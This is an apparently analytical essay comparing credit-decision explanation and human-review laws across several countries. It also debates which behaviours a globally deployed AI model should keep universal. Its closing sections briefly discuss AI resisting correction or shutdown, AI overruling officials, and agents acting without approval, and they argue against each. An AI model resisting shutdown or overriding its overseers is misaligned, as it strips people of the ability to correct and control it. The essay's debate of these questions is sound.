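A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve every refusal without reading it, then claiming that a human decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could not explain the score, and the bureau would not have to. The same reasoning probably applies to an employee who always follows the bank's own model, though the judgment did not settle that.

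Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person facing an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit firm had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If the firm wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the material to an authority or a court, which would weigh the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to information.

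The Court suggested that a firm could meet this duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, seldom shows that the bank was wrong. The Court also held that the explanation is meant to let people contest decisions, so a bank could follow the Court's suggestion and still leave the borrower without the evidence she needs to do so.

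The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for ordinary loans. It covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can demand a clear explanation, give her own view and have the lender review the decision.

For now, the AI Act adds little to these rights. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The postponed duties include human oversight, under Article 14, and telling people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them. The systems affected include those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The official reason for the delay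 was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

From December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to a system already in use only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that leaves its scoring model largely alone might therefore avoid them for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

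It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation. The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed it, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then. Article 86 will matter most when an employee makes a decision with a model's help, because the GDPR's right to an explanation is clearest when no human takes part.

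The law firm COBALT points out that Article 50's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the other delays. These duties cover the bank's chat assistant. If a system that generates text, images, audio or video was on the market before that date, its provider had until 2 December to comply with the rule on marking its output.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a separate Digital Omnibus on data law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize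 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

A European borrower can use her GDPR rights without a lawyer. She can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, which can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. She can also go to court or ask a non-profit organisation to act for her.

### United States

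Americans who were refused credit gained a right to reasons in 1976, decades before AI became a widespread concern. Congress added the right to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it had passed in 1974, when lenders often refused women or demanded a husband's signature. A lender normally has 30 days to decide on a completed application and tell the applicant. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, telling her that she did not reach the lender's cut-off score is not enough.

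In the example, the bank's letter might give "length of employment" as a reason, but it would not have to mention software or explain how her time in the job affected her score. If the bank relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the bureau's name, any credit score the bank used and a free copy of the report. She can dispute errors in the report. Neither act gives her a right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

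She can, however, sue a lender that violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for compensation, legal costs and up to 10,000 dollars in punitive damages. Borrowers can also bring class actions, and federal regulators enforce the Act too.

Colorado will add to these rights on 1 January 2027, though by much less than it had planned. In 2024 it passed a broad law on high-risk AI that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating. The state repealed that law this May, before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry that the 2024 law was too prescriptive.

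The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, focuses on disclosure. A bank must give notice before software materially influences a loan decision. If the bank refuses the loan, it has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played and how the applicant can find out more, including what types of personal data were used. A federal credit notice is enough if it covers the same points. The bank can withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so.

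She can also ask the bank to correct wrong facts about her, such as her salary, but it does not have to change "opinions, predictions, scores". The law does not require a new score after a correction. To get a new score, she would need the law's other remedy, human review, which the bank must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado defines this review more precisely than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. But a bank may not have to offer any review if it can show that doing so would be "commercially unreasonable", which the act does not define. The attorney general has until 1 January to issue rules on how the section works.

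Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Borrowers get no new right to sue, and companies usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the state takes action. The legislature set aside 46,190 dollars for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The start date was still uncertain when the governor signed the law, because a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

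### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains a right similar to the European one. Article 24 lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects her rights or interests, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The article has no exception for contracts, so her right to refuse is broader on paper than a European borrower's. But it does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. It also does not specify what the bank must do if she rejects the decision, so she might get a human decision or no loan.

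If the bank ignores her request, she can sue. When a violation affects many people, prosecutors and certain consumer organisations can also bring a case. For serious violations, regulators can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

Chinese banking rules also require human checks that do not depend on a borrower's request. The 2020 rules on internet lending require commercial banks to supplement automatic approval with manual review and to define what triggers the review. This gives the regulator some assurance that people are watching the model, but the rules do not let the borrower demand a review.

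Since March 2022, China has also required companies to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China about any recommendation algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Companies submit their own assessment of the algorithm, but the public sees only a short summary. Generative AI services that could have the same kind of influence must also undergo a security assessment. These rules are more relevant to the bank's chat assistant than to its scoring model, which has little to do with public opinion.

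Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, as well as hidden marks in the file's data. A Chinese internet user may therefore see many labels and still know nothing about the model that assessed her loan application.

### Japan, South Korea and Brazil

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, contains no penalties and gives the borrower no rights against the bank. It calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy on AI, and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance. Japan's personal information law lets her see and correct data about herself, but has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22.

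The bank may still tell her why it refused her. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, has guidelines for checking whether they have arrangements to explain refusals as far as possible, in light of the customer's circumstances and past dealings with the bank. A bank that ignored these guidelines could expect questions from the agency. Since November 2024, the credit bureau CIC has also voluntarily let people see their credit score, from 200 to 800, and the main reasons for it. But the bank may have refused her for reasons other than those behind her score.

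South Korea gives the borrower much stronger rights. Since 2020 its credit information law has let people ask whether a lender assessed them automatically, what the result was and which main criteria it used. They can submit information in their favour, have errors corrected and ask for a new score. In March 2024 the country's general data protection law added a right to refuse fully automated decisions, but it exempts decisions needed to enter into a contract, which probably include most loan decisions.

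Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It classes loan screening as "high-impact" AI, which requires advance notice to users, human supervision and a plan for explaining results where technically possible. These duties apply to companies that develop AI or provide products and services that use it. How far they apply to a bank that only uses another company's model is debatable. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

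Under Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law, people can request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including those about their credit profile. The organization responsible for the decision must also explain its criteria and procedures on request, apart from trade secrets. If it withholds information on those grounds, the data protection agency can audit the system for discrimination.

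In Brazil, the review need not involve a human. The law passed in 2018 required review by a person, but the government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. His government argued that human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable, interfere with the analysis of credit risk and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. A bank can therefore use the same software to make a decision and to review it when a customer complains. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation, to contest decisions and to have a human review them.

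### Is legal culture the reason?

Legal culture is one explanation for these differences. European law gives individuals rights and provides public authorities to enforce them. American law makes companies disclose information and relies heavily on customers to shop around or sue. China requires companies to report to the state, and Japan prefers to have officials guide companies informally. South Korea and Brazil combine European-style rights with strong sectoral regulators or consumer litigation.

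The best-known account of the transatlantic difference is *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004) by the legal historian James Whitman. He argued that continental Europeans treat privacy mainly as a matter of dignity, which includes control over how one appears to others, while Americans treat it mainly as liberty, above all freedom from the state in one's own home. One of his examples was credit reporting, where Europeans were much more offended than Americans that businesses could freely obtain a person's financial history. He traced the European attitude to a long process in which ordinary people gained the protection of honour that had once belonged to aristocrats. He stressed that the contrast is one of degree.

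Whitman's account is about privacy, but it fits the history of rules on automated decisions fairly well. In 1978 France prohibited decisions that assessed human behaviour based solely on an automated profile, a forerunner of the GDPR's Article 22. In the same decade, American regulators treated statistically sound credit scoring as a possible improvement on loan officers and their prejudices. Meg Leta Jones's *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017) describes European law as protecting people's dignity from full automation, and American law as valuing the fairness and objectivity of computers. If so, American borrowers get no human reviewer partly because regulators were concerned about human prejudice in lending.

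The legal sociologist Takeyoshi Kawashima gave the classic cultural explanation for Japan in a 1963 essay. He argued that Japanese people preferred informal settlements to going to court, because a ruling that one side was right would damage relationships. On this view, guidance from a supervisor suits Japanese borrowers better than a right to sue.

John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, challenged the view that tradition kept Japanese people out of court in *The Myth of the Reluctant Litigant* (1978). Japanese people had gone to court more often before the Second World War than after it, which is hard to explain if a fading tradition was holding them back. Haley blamed institutions. Japan had few judges and lawyers, cases took years, and the state controlled how many people could enter the legal profession. People who avoid slow and expensive courts may look as if they dislike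 conflict, and a government can then cite that supposed dislike as a reason not to improve the courts.

The same objection applies to accounts that attribute China's AI rules to deference to authority. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chinese legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the recent rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry. That is an economic strategy, which the government could change. Chinese respondents are also about as interested in transparency as Americans are, which counts against explaining the rules by deference.

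Some of the most important differences between legal systems began as political decisions. Brazil lacks a right to human review because a president vetoed it on economic grounds. Colorado replaced its AI law within two years, and its residents' basic attitudes to authority can hardly have changed in that time. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI because standards were late and businesses complained about costs.

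Countries also readily adopt legal wording from other cultures. Article 24 in China, Article 20 in Brazil and Korea's right to refuse automated decisions all resemble the GDPR, despite the countries' very different histories. Legal culture therefore does little to explain whether a country has such a right, but it may better explain how people use it. If Chinese borrowers rarely demanded explanations while many Brazilians sued for them, habits and expectations might be part of the reason, along with cost, fear and the chance of winning.

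### Does the law follow public demand?

The best evidence on whether a major AI law matches public opinion comes from *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 1,413 adults in Germany, France, Spain and the United States about 48 AI systems. The AI Act prohibits ten of these systems, treats 26 as high-risk and imposes hardly any duties on the other 12, such as one that summarises books. Each participant assessed four randomly chosen systems. They rated the danger each posed to 13 rights and values, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk), and chose whether it should be banned, "regulated in some way" or left unregulated.

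Participants rated all the systems as moderately risky. If they had agreed with the Act, prohibited systems would have scored around 6 and the least risky ones between 0 and 2. The largest gap between prohibited and minimal-risk systems was 0.67 points, for risk to personal liberty. Most people wanted every system regulated, including the book summariser, but few wanted bans. Even among the prohibited systems, support for a ban reached only about one participant in four.

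Lima and colleagues conclude that people may prefer minimum standards for all AI systems over the Act's risk tiers. The GDPR is closer to that approach because it applies some duties to all processing of personal data and adjusts the measures it requires to the risk.

The survey is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. "Regulated in some way" was the middle of three options and had no stated drawback, so it was a safe choice for anyone unsure. Participants saw only a one-line description of each system, and Lima and colleagues acknowledge that many may have been unable to tell a dangerous use from a harmless one. If so, the answers show general caution about AI more than a considered objection to tiers.

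Respondents to AlgoSoc's survey of six countries wanted regulation only for high-risk systems. This may be compatible with the finding, despite the apparent contradiction, because a person can agree that only risky AI needs rules and then, when asked about particular systems, consider nearly all of them risky. If so, people accept the principle behind the AI Act but would count many more systems as high-risk. Neither survey included a question about what people would do if strict rules made a harmless tool more expensive.

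Participants also rated the importance of ten of the Act's requirements from 0 to 6. Accuracy, robustness and safety had the highest average, 4.58, and human oversight the lowest, 4.05. The low rating for oversight is surprising because American job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued a human decision-maker as much as a large cut in wrongful rejections. The wording probably explains some of the difference. Lima and colleagues asked about designing a system "to support human oversight", which sounds like a task for engineers, while the job seekers had to imagine a machine rejecting them. The ten averages were also only half a point apart. Because the list omitted appeals and explanations of individual decisions, we can't tell from the survey whether people want the right in Article 86.

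Participants in all four countries saw similar risks and gave the requirements similar importance, though Germans and Americans were slightly more willing to ban the systems that the Act prohibits. Lima and colleagues had expected more disagreement because Europe and the United States regulate AI so differently. If Germans and Americans want roughly the same rules, public demand cannot explain why a German borrower can insist on human review when most American borrowers cannot. Participants were not asked to choose between a regulator and a lawsuit, however, and they might have disagreed about that.

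Colorado's law may also have moved away from public demand. Stanford HAI found that more Americans expected federal regulation of AI to do too little than too much, and applicants in Wang and colleagues' study clearly preferred employers who offered human review on request. Yet the state narrowed its law under pressure from industry and the federal government, and required human review only where commercially reasonable. This evidence is indirect because most of the respondents live outside Colorado. Some Coloradans may also have accepted the argument that the original law would drive companies away.

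People in Japan want AI regulated, and want a right to complain, about as much as people in other surveyed countries do. Yet Japan's AI Promotion Act contains neither that right nor any penalties. The surveys had no question about whether people wanted penalties, so Japanese law may still satisfy those who want the government to watch companies and step in if something goes wrong.

China's law matches public opinion in one respect. Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents strongly preferred governments to firms as regulators, and their government regulates AI closely. But the law may have shaped the opinion, since people who have only ever seen the state supervise technology companies will find that natural, just as Europeans may have come to expect data protection authorities. Most people know too little about AI law for it to influence their views directly, so any influence probably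 comes through experience, such as seeing a label or receiving a letter that explains a decision.

Lawmakers also have to hear what the public wants. From February to June 2020, the European Commission consulted the public on its plans for AI regulation. According to Lima and colleagues, 55 per cent of responses from business and industry supported limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 39 per cent of those from citizens. The final Act largely took the approach that business preferred. The 406 citizens who replied had chosen to take part, so they may not have represented the wider public. Only seven citizens responded when the Commission asked for comments on a more detailed plan that summer.

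## Should a model used worldwide follow one standard or many?

A developer whose model is used worldwide should keep a few behaviours the same everywhere and let users adjust the rest. Surveys support having the model tell people everywhere that they are dealing with AI and ask before it takes important actions. They don't support using one style of explanation for everyone, even within one country. The model should also accept correction and shutdown everywhere, mainly because a failure in one country could harm people in others.

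### Three policies

Suppose a company offers an assistant in 100 countries. It answers questions, books flights, fills in forms and pays bills. The company could make it behave the same way everywhere, make a version for each country, or set a common minimum standard and let people choose their own settings above it.

A model is easiest to check when it behaves the same way everywhere. If the assistant denies being an AI, that is a fault in every country, and no government can demand a weaker version on the grounds that the company already sells one in another country. Published rules also help outsiders criticise a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives this as one purpose of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

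A version for each country could help people whom a standard model serves badly. In a survey for Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), many users said they had to switch from their main language to English, or got inadequate answers because the model did not understand their culture. Some said it had violated their cultural norms. Cohere has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells language models, but the complaints are plausible. *Global AI Cultures* argues that more attention to culture would make AI fairer and more efficient.

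A common minimum standard protects everyone and leaves people free to disagree about the rest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe one such proposal, "personalisation within bounds" by Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues, which lets people adapt a model as long as they don't break certain community rules. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what those rules are.

### When does a country setting help?

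Separate settings for two countries satisfy more people than one shared setting only if the countries' majorities want different things. For two choices from the surveys described earlier, the table shows the share of people in each group who would get a setting they did not choose. The shared setting is the one with more support when both groups count equally.

| Choice | Groups | One shared setting | A setting for each group |
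|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies disclose their use of AI? | Japan / Indonesia | 32% / 9% | 32% / 9% |
| Should AI have autonomy? | Chinese / European Americans | 24% / 72% | 24% / 28% |

Most people in Japan and Indonesia favour disclosure, so letting each country choose its own rule would produce the same rule in both and benefit nobody. But the Chinese and European American participants in Ge and colleagues' study mostly wanted opposite things. Giving each of these groups its own setting would cut the average share of people with a setting they didn't want from 48 to 26 per cent.

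That still leaves about a quarter of each group with an assistant they did not want. A setting that each person can adjust would serve them too, if they know about it and use it. Many people never change their settings, so the default matters even when it is easy to change.

### Saying that it is an AI

Disclosure of AI use is the best candidate for a universal rule. In the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, no more than about 20 per cent of people in any country opposed compulsory disclosure, since some of those who did not agree with it had no firm view. The rule therefore overrides few people anywhere, and those who don't care whether they are talking to a machine only have to read one extra line. Without disclosure, someone who does care might confide in the assistant or lend it money, believing it is a person.

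People also seem to keep supporting disclosure after discussing it. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they consistently prioritised being told when they were interacting with an agent. Meta and the five other companies that worked with Stanford on the forum have an interest in how people see agents, though a finding in favour of disclosure does not obviously serve that interest.

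The same rule can be worded differently in different languages. The assistant could introduce itself as an AI in whatever way is natural in Arabic or Japanese, and users could decide whether they want to be reminded of this during a long conversation. But no setting should let it claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

### How human should it sound?

An assistant can say that it is an AI and still chat like a friend. People disagree about whether they want that.

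Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found this disagreement in 1,500 instructions written by English-speaking online workers and taken from a dataset called PRISM. One researcher read every instruction and recorded which values its writer requested, rejected or was unsure about. A second researcher independently checked a tenth of them. The two researchers' agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

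About 15 per cent of the answers mentioned how humanlike the AI should be. Of these, 57 per cent were in favour of a humanlike AI, 33 per cent were against it and 10 per cent were mixed. Some people wanted emotional support, or at least the illusion of empathy. Others wanted the AI to remain distant, and a few worried that it would replace human relationships.

The usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, handles such disagreements badly. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair they are shown. A "reward model" learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually has the same form as the logit model in choice experiments, with scores in place of values.

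Leaving out mixed answers, 63 per cent of the people who mentioned the subject in PRISM wanted a humanlike AI and 37 per cent did not. If their choices between answers split the same way, a reward model trained on those choices would score a humanlike answer 0.53 higher than a machinelike one. A chatbot trained only to maximise that score would then be humanlike every time, even for the 37 per cent who did not want that. Training usually limits how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, which weakens this effect. But if the reward model has no information about who is asking, it cannot score the same answer differently for different people.

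Comparisons also don't record why people chose an answer. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations, they found 12 responses that made factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Truthfulness was the most common request in the written instructions, so training on people's choices can work against what they say they want.

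### Do countries differ in how they react to humanlike AI?

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports two experiments on this question with 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own language for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mainly about everyday topics such as food. All knew it was an AI. Nearly 68 per cent found it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 76 per cent said they would prefer a more humanlike AI.

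When people explained their ratings, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent whether the AI understood their point of view, and 23 per cent its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul. Developers can adjust most of what people noticed, so they could make the degree of human likeness a setting.

The second experiment tested what happens when developers adjust how humanlike the AI is. The researchers recruited 400 people each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and randomly varied the AI's design and sociability. The version with the more humanlike design had a human name and icon, wrote informally and took varying amounts of time to reply. The more sociable version showed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

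People rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points worth real money. Any points they sent to the AI tripled, and the AI then decided how many to return. People sent the most and least humanlike versions almost exactly the same number of points, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

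These averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more willing to use the AI again, more likely to see it as a friend and more likely to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but low sociability had the opposite effects. The researchers conclude that governance should adapt to culture instead of restricting humanlike AI everywhere.

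However, the experiments provide only weak support for country settings. Each version had about 100 users per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The researchers estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 estimates. Even if no version had any effect anywhere, about five of those would look statistically significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory and don't draw firm conclusions about any one country. They planned to include China but couldn't because access to the model was blocked there. All four researchers worked for Google at the time, and Google sells chatbots that blanket restrictions would affect.

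### Country settings can stereotype people

The same experiments illustrate the main objection to country settings, which is that people within a country differ widely. In the six countries where people found the AI most humanlike, the average rating was 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.29 in the other four. Ratings varied so much within each group of countries that, if they follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower group would rate the AI as more humanlike than a random person from the higher group about a third of the time. A developer who assumed that all Brazilians want a warm assistant and all Germans a dry one would often be wrong, and would also have to decide which setting to give people who live outside their home country.

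In the PRISM answers, too, region did not predict well what a person would ask for. Respondents from German-speaking and neighbouring parts of Europe were 21 percentage points more likely than others to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty or considering several views. This was the largest regional difference that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale highlight, but only 18 per cent of the whole sample asked for caution, so even in that region most people did not mention it. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to mention truthfulness. The researchers had no theory to test and looked at many possible links, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The sample also had few people from the Global South and included only people who could write in English.

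People seem to want AI that fits their culture. In October 2024, Stanford and Meta held a forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people took part in five separate national deliberations, while 1,033 others answered the same surveys without deliberating. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported culturally or regionally tailored agents more than standardised ones.

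Indian and American participants in the 2025 forum also preferred tailored agents, but they wanted the agent to ask about their preferences instead of inferring them from their location or language. This would nearly solve the problem of stereotyping. An assistant could ask a new user how formal it should be and which holidays she observes, instead of guessing her views from her telephone number. Language is a partial exception, since the assistant has to choose one to ask the question in.

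### Giving reasons

The argument for universal disclosure doesn't settle how an assistant should explain itself. Disclosure is close to a yes-or-no choice, and most people everywhere choose yes, but explanations differ in length, tone, detail and the evidence they cite. If a country's people were split equally among four preferred styles, any single style would disappoint three-quarters of them, even if they all wanted an explanation.

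Preferences do seem to be divided in this way. In PRISM, 19 per cent of people wanted what the researchers call interpretability, which for most of them meant plain or brief language. A smaller number of them wanted the AI to be open about its methods or sources. Some of those who asked for truth wanted all the facts and arguments so they could form their own opinion, which a short summary of expert consensus would not let them do. Another 18 per cent asked the AI not to be biased or influence their opinions, so they might object to an explanation that argues hard for its conclusion.

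There is no good evidence for setting these styles by country. Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody has shown that cultures differ in whether they want AI decisions explained by the workings of the model or by outside circumstances. In their PRISM answers, many people made conditional requests, such as one behaviour by default and another if the user asks for it. A personal setting can implement such a request directly.

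But an assistant should not be free to vary everything. The bank's assistant could explain the loan refusal to the woman in two sentences or two pages, warmly or formally. Either way, she needs to know which facts the bank used and what cut-off it applied, or she can't tell whether she has grounds for a complaint. A "simple" setting that left out her recorded salary would make the explanation easier to read but the refusal harder to challenge. The common minimum should therefore cover the content a person needs to challenge a decision, and leave the presentation up to them. The legal right to that content varies by country, and the assistant can pass on only what the bank gives it.

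### Asking before acting

Most people want an AI agent to check with them before it does something important. The evidence comes partly from the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tries to give the public more say over AI. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. The sixth round was about agents, and the project's staff say it surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries.

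The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten Global Dialogues respondents preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if that made the agents slower. This is better evidence than answers to a simple question about whether asking is good, because respondents had to accept slower agents in exchange. The figure is close to the 77 per cent of consumers in Greater China who wanted to approve an agent's actions in Blackbox's survey. However, the Global Dialogues sample averages only about 14 people per country, too few to show whether the majority holds in each one.

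Participants also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo. Three-quarters thought it very important to have automatic refunds when an AI causes a financial loss, and 94 per cent of those who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error.

If agents needed permission for everything, users would find it a nuisance and soon approve every step without reading it. Booking a trip might involve opening 50 web pages, comparing 20 flights and filling in three forms. People in the 2025 forum were content for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to these if the agent needed their final approval.

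The common minimum could therefore require an agent to ask before it spends money, shares private information or does anything that is hard to reverse. Users could then set their own limits, for example by letting it spend up to 20 euros without asking. This would suit most of the two in ten who don't want to be asked. A user's permission should count only for her own affairs, since she can't consent on behalf of a colleague whose files the agent might delete.

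People may also accept more autonomy when they can see what an agent is doing. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in the five-country forum were less comfortable with agents completing tasks alone without transparency. The minimum standard would therefore benefit from including a record of the agent's actions, even for users who have opted out of most approval requests.

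### Accepting correction and shutdown

Public opinion is a weaker basis for requiring a model to accept correction and shutdown than for requiring disclosure. The closest survey question comes from the Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28 per cent of participants thought AI should overrule existing rules or officials when it calculates that the result would be better. Some of them may have been thinking of corrupt officials, and probably few imagined a model refusing to let its developer switch it off. Still, a fixed rule on correction and shutdown might go against more people's views than one on disclosure would.

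There are better reasons to require models to accept correction everywhere. A model that resists correction can harm people who never chose to use it, including people in other countries, whereas an assistant's warmth mainly affects its user. Versions for different countries would probably also share the same underlying model, so if developers tolerated resistance in one version, it might appear in another. Other standards also depend on correction, because if an assistant starts hiding that it is an AI, or paying bills without asking, somebody has to be able to stop it and fix the fault.

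People disagree more about who should oversee the model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that 31.9 per cent of people in Asia trusted AI companies and fewer trusted their government, while people in Europe trusted government more than AI companies. It adds that the oversight people ask for often depends on whether their society tends to trust institutions or technology. These are averages for continents, and Asia includes both Singapore, where trust in government is very high, and Japan, where it is low. But they are a reason to keep the rule about how the model behaves separate from the rule about who has authority over it.

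Accepting a shutdown is different from obeying every order. An assistant could shut down whenever its operator tells it to and still refuse to help that operator spy on users. Without this distinction, a rule meant to keep AI under human control would make the assistant do almost anything its operator ordered.

### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already combine fixed rules with adjustable ones. OpenAI's Model Spec contains some rules that nobody using the company's models can override, others that businesses building on the models can change, and defaults that users can change. The late 2025 version also bars models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is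 shaped.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, a business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude may object to being corrected or shut down but must not use illegitimate means to prevent it. The constitution's guidance on local norms is less specific: Claude should behave in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, which leaves much to Claude's judgement when those people disagree.

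On two of the four behaviours, at least one major developer has adopted a rule much like the common minimum. These documents describe what the companies intend, and models don't always behave as intended.

### Whose values go into the minimum?

A common minimum standard can spread its author's values as easily as a complete one can. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2025) warns that non-Western countries may see the existing body of AI ethics and regulation as colonialism by other means, because it disregards their values. This risk is real when a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, write the rules for everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give the example of Anthropic's 2023 constitution, in which the company tried to include other perspectives by asking for the response least likely to offend "a non-western audience", a phrase that treats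 most of humanity as one audience.

Developers have tried to answer this objection by consulting the public. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution for AI. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that all of them were American.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed parts of the Spec where the two differed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts agreement with the Spec at 80 per cent and says participants were originally from more than 50 countries. In a follow-up, OpenAI let participants write their own criteria for good answers and rate how much each one mattered to them. This records reasons that are lost when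 people only choose between two answers.

An overall figure of 80 per cent is reassuring, but it could hide a minority who agree with the Spec much less often. If nine-tenths of participants agreed with it 84 per cent of the time and the other tenth agreed 44 per cent of the time, the overall figure would still be 80 per cent. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. People have some reason to be wary of this, since 55 per cent of Global Dialogues participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies behind them.

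Keeping the minimum short is a better protection than consultation alone. It should contain only rules that most people accept wherever researchers have asked, or that protect people other than the user. For example, about 11 per cent of PRISM answers mentioned restrictions on controversial content. Of those, 65 per cent asked for restrictions and 23 per cent rejected them, often as censorship. Some restrictions, such as refusing to help terrorists, clearly protect other people. But a developer that added its own views on politeness or politics to the minimum would be imposing its taste on people worldwide.

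### When governments speak for a culture

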